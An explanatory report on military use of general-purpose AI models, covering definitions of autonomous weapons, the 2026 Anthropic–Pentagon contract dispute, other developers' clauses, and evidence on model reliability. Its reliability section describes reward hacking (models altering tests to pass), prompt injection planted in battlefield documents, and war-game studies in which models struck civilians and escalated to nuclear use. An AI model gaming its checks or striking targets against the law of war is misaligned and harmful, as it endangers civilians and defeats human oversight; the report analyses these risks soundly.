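# Developer Responsibility and Human Control in the Military Use of AI Models

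## What is an autonomous weapon, and where does an AI model fit in one?

Several companies that train general-purpose AI models now sell them to armed forces. The kind of model that answers questions and writes code for office workers can also summarise intelligence, plan missions and propose targets. In early 2026 this trade led to an open conflict in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) to designate the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from national security systems. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer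 from the AI news site Transformer.

The phrase "fully autonomous weapon" has no single agreed meaning, and a model can contribute a great deal to an attack without being built into a weapon.

### Who selects the target

Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot, and steer itself to impact.

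Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific group", but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile against the six tanks at a crossroads has therefore selected the target. If the operator instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model within twenty kilometres, the weapon selects the targets, which makes it autonomous.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes autonomy as a capability that AI enables, but much simpler software can supply it too. Since the 1970s, navies have used radar-guided guns that pick out and shoot down incoming missiles by preset criteria.

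Soldiers, diplomats and engineers also describe autonomy by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. For example, a person selects the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, and the drone then carries out the rest of the attack, including the final strike. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the Phalanx gun on US warships in its automatic mode. With a human *out of the loop*, the system attacks and no person can intervene.

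There are few clear cases of out-of-the-loop weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. But it also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, so the V2U is perhaps best seen as the nearest thing to an example. In an unproven account from June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry said that drones with no link to any operator had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier.

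Autonomy appeals to militaries because most drones need a continuous radio link, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut, and a lot of people to operate them. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

### A base under drone attack

Take an air base with radar, cameras and several automatic guns, and a dozen small drones on their way towards it. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, is a gun of roughly this kind. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) presents it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field, although the functions it lists (detecting drones, tracking them, aiming firearms at them) stop just short of firing. The defence of the base goes through six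 steps, which overlap in practice:

1. **Detect.** A radar or camera picks up something moving.
2. **Classify.** Software sorts the objects into drones, birds and friendly aircraft.
3. **Rank.** Somebody or something puts the drones in order of danger, by speed, heading, likely payload and what lies in their path.
4. **Decide.** A person or a program settles whether to shoot, at which drone and with which gun, given where the bullets will come down.
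5. **Fire.** The gun follows its target and shoots.
6. **Assess.** Cameras show whether the drone fell, and the cycle ends or starts again.

A narrow image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label with a score, such as "quadcopter, 0.94". It fits naturally in the second step. Similar models can help spot objects in video, keep the gun aimed at a moving drone and check whether the drone is still flying afterwards. These models are small and fast. According to Transformer, some drones of the kind already in use in Ukraine use a vision model on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer about the size of a bank card) to judge in a split second whether something is a target, while everything else happens on remote servers.

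A large language model is much bigger. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developer sets by training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training gets it to follow instructions, and many such models now accept images as well. The largest ones run in data centres and produce an answer fragment by fragment, often over several seconds, so they are poorly suited to keeping a gun aimed at a drone.

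Ranking and deciding are different because they draw on many kinds of information. The base has radar tracks, a schedule of friendly flights, rules about when its guards may shoot, and perhaps a report from that morning that the enemy has started sending unarmed decoys first. A language model can take in all of this at once and produce a ranked list with reasons. After the shooting, it could also compare camera images and radio reports and draft the assessment.

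On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when engineers connect it to tools, which are other programs it can trigger. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the model's input. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a query for every radar track within five kilometres. The software runs the query and adds the result to the input. The model then writes its next request, and this continues until the task is done. At the base, one tool might fetch radar tracks, another might look up flight plans, and a third might send a target to a gun.

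Without the third tool, the agent is an adviser, and nothing happens until a person acts on its list. If the agent has that tool and no approval step is required, the agent and the gun together select and engage targets without further human action, even though neither the model nor the gun has changed. The sales label "agentic AI" is little help to a buyer trying to distinguish these two setups. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* points out that some firms use it for software that runs tools and workflows by itself, while others stress an interface in ordinary language.

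### From developer to operator

The company that trains a model rarely builds the weapon. Four parties are involved. The *developer* trains the model and sets its terms of use. An *integrator*, usually a defence contractor, builds the model into a military system and chooses which data and tools to connect. The *deploying military* decides where and how to use that system, and an *operator* runs it. The best-known American system of this type is the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the integrator. According to CSIS, Maven brings together sensor feeds, platforms and algorithms for intelligence and targeting, and the deputy defense secretary made it a formal program of record in March 2026.

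The developer and the operator are at opposite ends of this chain, and each knows little about the other's end. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may never learn that an integrator has connected the model to a gun. The operator can see the ranked list but probably has little idea why the model put one drone above another.

A developer that wants to limit what happens further down has three means, and they fail in different ways.

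*Training* can make a model refuse certain requests. The limit is then part of the model's weights and remains when the model is copied or moved. But the model can base a refusal only on its input. A request to sort twelve radar tracks by speed looks the same in a war, an exercise and a computer game, and it may not show whether a person will check the answer.

*Run-time safeguards* work while the model is in use. A developer can screen requests and answers with a classifier, here a separate model that flags or blocks forbidden content. It can also keep the model on servers it can access and distribute no copies. OpenAI's agreement uses both methods. It provides for classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and for deployment only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the drones themselves. Transformer reports two objections. First, networks can connect battlefield drones to distant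 data centres, so a model may shape most of an attack from the cloud. Second, a person with knowledge of the negotiations told The Verge that a classifier could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a strike before it happened. The second objection seems hard to answer for the base, since the classifier could check the ranked list but not observe what the operator did.

A *usage policy* is a set of contract terms on what the customer may not do. It is the only place where a developer can require a person's approval and have that requirement cover events the model does not detect. The terms cannot physically prevent a prohibited use. They work if the military follows them or if the developer finds out that it has not, and both sides must interpret them the same way.

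### The argument over the definition

In 2026 governments and specialists were still arguing about what counts as an autonomous weapon. At the United Nations, the argument was among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, chair of their expert group, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister put the number of countries in agreement at 128. The group's report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator.

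Negotiators spent months on single words in the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament organization that follows the talks, records that the chair put "identify" back in beside "select and engage". The extra verb can narrow the category, because a weapon must then identify, select and engage targets by itself to count. The negotiating group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), included a clause that a weapon still counts when a person sets the parameters of its targets, which favors a broader category. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition.

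Shortly before the group adopted its text without a vote, In den Bosch read out how the group understood it. According to the machine transcript published by the United Nations, the test is what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording about a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have chosen and a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that attacks within a class still counts as autonomous. This distinction is close to the one the American directive makes with the term "specific target group". Turkey joined the consensus but put on record that it considered the definition merely descriptive, and that the text did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Austria complained afterwards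 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Bondar and Mande want the new definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that chooses targets and commands the weapons, because they think people still read the old one as describing drones and missiles. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for only an update.

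American sources disagree about what the existing directive means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" or "full autonomy" and contrasts them with weapons under supervision. But the directive's own definition expressly includes supervised weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Because the directive has a category for weapons that fire without further operator input, that claim holds only if the person who switched the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

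The gun at the air base shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose its software can fire without approval and the base can choose between three settings.

| Setting | Directive 3000.09 | Congressional Research Service | UN text, as the chair explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each shot | Semi-autonomous, if the military intends no other mode | In the loop | Autonomous, because the gun could fire alone |
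| Gun fires by itself, operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | On the loop | Autonomous |
| Gun fires by itself, nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Out of the loop, "full autonomy" | Autonomous |

The scope of a contract's ban on "fully autonomous" use depends on how the term is defined. Under the Congressional Research Service's definition, the ban forbids only the bottom setting. If the term covers everything the directive classes as autonomous, the ban also forbids the middle setting, which is the ordinary way of defending a base against a swarm. Under the chair's capability test, the gun is an autonomous weapon even at the top setting, though a ban on *use* would more naturally depend on what the military did with the gun than on what the gun could do. Under the defence official's usage, the ban might forbid nothing, because a person always turns the gun on.

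The directive is unclear about the top row. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do, so a gun that could fire without human approval, but that the military intends to use only with approval, fits both definitions.

The case is harder still if a language-model agent in a data centre ranks the drones and sends the first one to the gun, and the operator has two seconds to approve. A person is formally in the loop, but may not have enough time to make a real decision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for such decisions, because an operator with less time may approve whatever the system proposes. But the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include this gun. OpenAI's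 terms forbid the use of its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that today's models are not reliable enough to "power" fully autonomous ones. It is debatable whether an agent that only ranks targets does either. Under Bondar and Mande's proposed definition, the agent would itself become an autonomous weapon as soon as somebody removed the approval step.

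## Which military uses do AI developers refuse, and which do they allow?

In 2018 many Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then said it would not pursue follow-on work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The company also promised to keep its AI out of technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The project continued without Google and grew into the Maven Smart System.

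AI developers' blanket bans on military use did not last. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models also forbade military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The armed forces still made little use of such models at the time. Fortune (2024) described mostly small projects and tests, and a good deal of ordinary office work.

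In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced larger contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, maker of the Grok models). The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Under all four agreements, the companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", advise officials on the risks of future models, and refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

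Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have set. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence for that, because it also covers unarmed drones and self-driving supply trucks. The contracts do show that the companies agreed to help with combat well before any of them publicly argued with the department.

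### What Anthropic allowed

Anthropic was already doing extensive military work by then. The fullest public record of it is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

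By January 2026 the usage policy for this work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an opponent's computers). Its two prohibitions were mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic did not prohibit using its models to help people choose targets. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used the models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part, he said he did not know, and added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The restriction therefore depended on whether a person still made the decision to attack, and it allowed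 almost every use before that decision.

Anthropic could not enforce its limits on Claude Gov by technical means. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. By contrast, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and the government's lawyers later cited these refusals repeatedly. According to the US District Court, the refusals happened because the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

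### The order to remove limits

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". To get them, Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

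Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

Under an "any lawful use" term, the department, as the customer, controls much of the restriction on autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever the weapon, but no American law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out to Hegseth in a July 2026 letter (Warren, 2026). The main American limit is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite because it is department policy. The directive's wording might even allow the new board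 to waive parts of it.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

The department had made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth turned it into a general rule. In autumn 2025 they were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

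From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, debated the matter by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On 15 January he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they were based on knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

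The two sides later gave different accounts of one proposal. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the restrictions at a meeting on 4 December, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The US District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions could fit the same offer, because exceptions make a ban more flexible, but an officer who needs one during an operation has to wait for the company to respond.

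Anthropic said publicly that the draft contracts it had seen from the department would not uphold its two restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which responds to that argument. The two sides' drafts may have been close by the end. On 4 March, after the public break, Michael sent Amodei new wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Amodei also offered, more than once, to help the department move Claude off its systems if the department decided it needed another vendor. Hegseth did not take up that offer when he met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto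 over the department.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

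Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth issued his order to designate the company a little over an hour later.

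### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's public red lines include "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause it published on 28 February is narrower. Under that clause, the department may use the model for "all lawful purposes", and the ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

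The word "independently" probably limits the ban to cases in which no person confirms the target. The second condition matters more because it makes the ban depend on another rule. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. If the department's rules allow a base to run its anti-drone gun in automatic mode, the clause does not prohibit using an OpenAI model to choose the gun's targets. The clause gives OpenAI a contractual remedy, since the company could end the agreement over a use that was already against the rules.

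OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the terms. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contract law that this reading appears to be wrong. The published text seems to support them. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. This became a practical matter in June 2026, when the White House ordered an update of the directive.

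Besides the clause, OpenAI's case rests on its classifiers, its cloud-only deployment, and staff with security clearances who work alongside the military. The amendment it announced on 2 March concerned the surveillance of Americans and added nothing on weapons. A version of the contract dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the department to send OpenAI engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely.

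*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes another document from the same lawsuit, a version of the contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This document is harder to assess because accounts of its status conflict. OpenAI says it was a draft from the department and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if it was only a draft, it shows that the department wanted to loosen the model's trained refusals as well as the contract terms.

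### What Google, xAI and the others signed

Google signed an amended contract for classified work on 27 April 2026. A company spokesperson confirmed the amendment to Bloomberg, which reported that researchers at the company were protesting at the time (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google has not published the terms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* has the fullest version of the weapons clause, but it relies on a report by The Information. Reuters said in a story published in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify that report.

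According to the report, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". An earlier article in The Information says Google had proposed similar wording during the talks. Because the clause names target selection, it covers an agent that only picks the targets and leaves the firing to other software, which OpenAI's clause may not cover.

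The wording is soft in other ways. "Should not" reads more like an expectation than a prohibition, and "appropriate" is the same flexible adjective the department uses in its own directive. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it has Google help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its own settings. In the same article, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That may slightly overstate the problem, since the parties do "agree" to the sentence, but it is hard to see how Google would enforce it.

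Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a Pentagon prize challenge for building voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. But it has agreed to supply a general model that a contractor might connect to a weapon system.

xAI's terms are the least known. The company, now part of SpaceX, agreed in February 2026 to let the military use Grok on classified systems. In July Warren was still asking the department how xAI's contract language differed from everybody else's. The documents released to The Intercept on xAI and Google contain no section on oversight like the one in OpenAI's contract. But the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, so the absence says little.

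On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement included the phrase "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the reports on Google's contract make that doubtful. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

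The differences in wording show up most clearly in attacks on people. (Anthropic's restriction covers "lethal" warfare, so it may not apply to a gun that shoots down unmanned drones.)

| Use | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI's clause | Google's clause, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model proposes targets, a person decides on each attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the person's check is "appropriate" oversight |
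| Model selects targets and the weapon fires, an operator can stop it | Unclear: depends on whether supervised fire counts as "autonomous" | Allowed, unless another rule requires human control | Allowed, if the operator's role is "appropriate" oversight |
| Model selects targets and the weapon fires, nobody can stop it | Forbidden | Allowed, unless another rule requires human control | "Should not" happen, but Google has no veto |

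Anthropic's position differs most from the others in the bottom row, where its ban would hold regardless of the department's policy. All three companies allow roughly the same thing in the top row, which is much closer to how the military is known to have used these models.

### Models that anyone can download

A usage policy works best when the customer still needs something from the developer. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery, but the department would have had to return to Anthropic for the next model. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release increases that dependence.

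A developer gives up this leverage when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it themselves and train it further, which can remove its refusals. The developer cannot cut off these users or see what they ask the model. The licence may still forbid military use, but to enforce it the developer must discover the breach, identify the user and find a court with power over that user. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta could do little beyond stating that its licence forbade this use.

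The same weakness may soon apply to Reflection, one of the Pentagon's suppliers. DW describes it as a startup that makes open-source AI, although Warren noted in July that it had yet to release a model to the public. If the military has a copy of a public model and can download the next one like anyone else, a developer's threat to stop supplying it would have little effect.

### The position in December 2026

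The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System. Later that month, an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. In August, however, the district court in California had ruled that a designation under a different statute was unlawful.

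Google has kept its contract, and two Google DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left over it in October. According to EconoTimes, Kirsch told the BBC that the company's oversight was not sufficient for safe deployment in military and classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI principles. Those principles now call for human oversight and testing but no longer rule out weapons.

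## Are today's models too poorly understood to be trusted with weapons?

Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions in the negotiations but kept the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, mainly for a technical reason. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His objection was that frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, are not yet reliable enough to run them. The argument goes in steps:

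1. Models sometimes fail in ways that their developers cannot predict.
2. When a model controls a weapon, a failure can kill people, and nobody can reverse it.
3. Testing cannot yet show that such failures are rare enough to accept.
4. Until it can, a model should not select and attack targets with no human involved.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Amodei's emails to the department, which contain the first two steps. In them, he based Anthropic's proposals on Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes" and on the grave consequences of a mistake. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Anthropic filed in its other lawsuit, describes the mistake the company had in mind as an error by Claude that contributes to the death of American service members or civilians.

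The third step is mostly implicit in the statement, where Amodei wrote that the guardrails such weapons need "don't exist today". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says more bluntly that the company has never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic therefore cannot cite a trial in which Claude misdirected a weapon, so it reasons from Claude's failures at other work and the lack of evidence that Claude would do better here. That seems enough to justify withholding a product from an untested use, but it does not show how badly Claude would perform.

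Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the court that no existing AI system can reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Both companies compete with Anthropic, although Google has also invested in it.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

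Engineers write the rules of a conventional targeting program, so they can read a rule and work out what it will do. Nobody writes a language model's rules, so its developers learn how it behaves mainly by running it.

When an input is unlike any of the examples a model was trained on, the model still produces an output, but training has done little to determine what that output will be. At the air base under drone attack, smoke from a burning fuel depot might hide half the sky from the cameras while a friendly drone flies home off schedule. The model will rank the targets as usual, and the format of the list will not show that the situation is unlike the training examples.

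In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical problems from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. They then withheld between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added reports that contradicted one another. Performance fell sharply as more information was withheld. Even with full information, the models' tactical reasoning broke down in complex terrain and where one side was much stronger than the other.

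The same study found that the best closed models mostly kept to the law of war, while small models built for portable hardware had violation rates approaching 70%. Compressing a model to fit on such hardware also made it much worse. This is a problem for the military case for autonomy, because a drone with a jammed radio link cannot reach a large model in a data centre and has to rely on one it can carry.

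An enemy will also search for inputs that make the model fail. To fool an image classifier, they might use paint or decoys. A language model has a further weakness because it receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. An enemy may be able to redirect it by planting a sentence in a radio transcript or a captured document, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

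The department's case against Anthropic relied on a similar point. In the memorandum justifying the supply chain designation, Emil Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. He feared manipulation by Anthropic, but the US District Court found that the company has no access to a model once the department has it. If Michael was right about models in general, his point supports Anthropic's restriction, since an enemy has a much stronger motive than Anthropic to manipulate them.

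Even with familiar inputs and no enemy interference, a model can be wrong while sounding certain, which developers call hallucination. Anthropic told the court that this happens partly because a model samples each answer from a probability distribution rather than following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Engineers can remove most of that variation by making the model always pick the most likely next fragment of text, but this makes the errors repeatable without making them rarer. An operator can learn little about whether a ranking of twelve drones is right from how well reasoned it sounds.

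Training can also teach a model something its developer did not intend. It strengthens whatever behavior scores well with a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Suppose a simulator awards a point for each drone shot down and contains no friendly drones. A model trained in it could score highly by firing at everything that flies, and the flaw would not show until the model encountered a friendly drone.

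Developers call this reward hacking, and it happens in real models too. Some coding models, rewarded for passing tests, have learned to alter the tests or write the expected answers into the program instead of fixing it. Neither side in the California case disputed that models can depart from their trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision.

### How models decide in simulated wars

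Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) point out in *ARMOR 2025* that most safety tests for language models cover general social risks and leave out the law of war and the rules of engagement. Their benchmark covers both and revealed what they call critical gaps. A few other researchers have put models into simulated conflicts.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models acted for rival nations over several turns and chose actions, including strikes, from a catalogue. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of model affects a buyer's legal risk.

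Drinkall also scored how much civilian harm the models tolerated. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test would have missed that rise. Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Every turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

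Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of games, whether or not either side used a weapon. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

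The change in GPT-5.2's behavior matters more to the reliability argument than the totals do. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. A tester who had run only games without a time limit would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. However, each model appeared in only 14 games, and each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story. Models may also act more boldly in a text game than they would in a real crisis.

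The games also show how a model can misread an opponent. In one, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted only a threat. Written self-doubt did not make a model more careful either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

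All of these studies, including the one by Li and colleagues, test planning and advice, not control of a weapon. Deciding whether to escalate a crisis is a broader and more ambiguous task than deciding whether an object is an attacking drone, and a model could be bad at the first and good at the second. The studies support the claim that models' behaviour shifts with circumstances in ways that are hard to foresee, but they do not show how often a model controlling the gun at the air base would fail.

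### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers run a weapon-control model through *n* trials and see no dangerous failure. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *pn* ≈ 3, and the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

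If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 decisions. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if one trial fails.

Whether a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how many decisions the weapon makes. At that rate, an armed force whose systems make 10,000 such decisions a month should expect about one dangerous failure a month. Amodei's statement gives no threshold, so it is hard to say when Anthropic would be satisfied.

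For software alone, 30,000 trials is not many. Chupilkin (2026) collected 12,800 judgments for a single experiment in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. But 30,000 trials with real drones and a real gun would take 300 days at 100 a day. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of release, which would require 1,000 trials a day.

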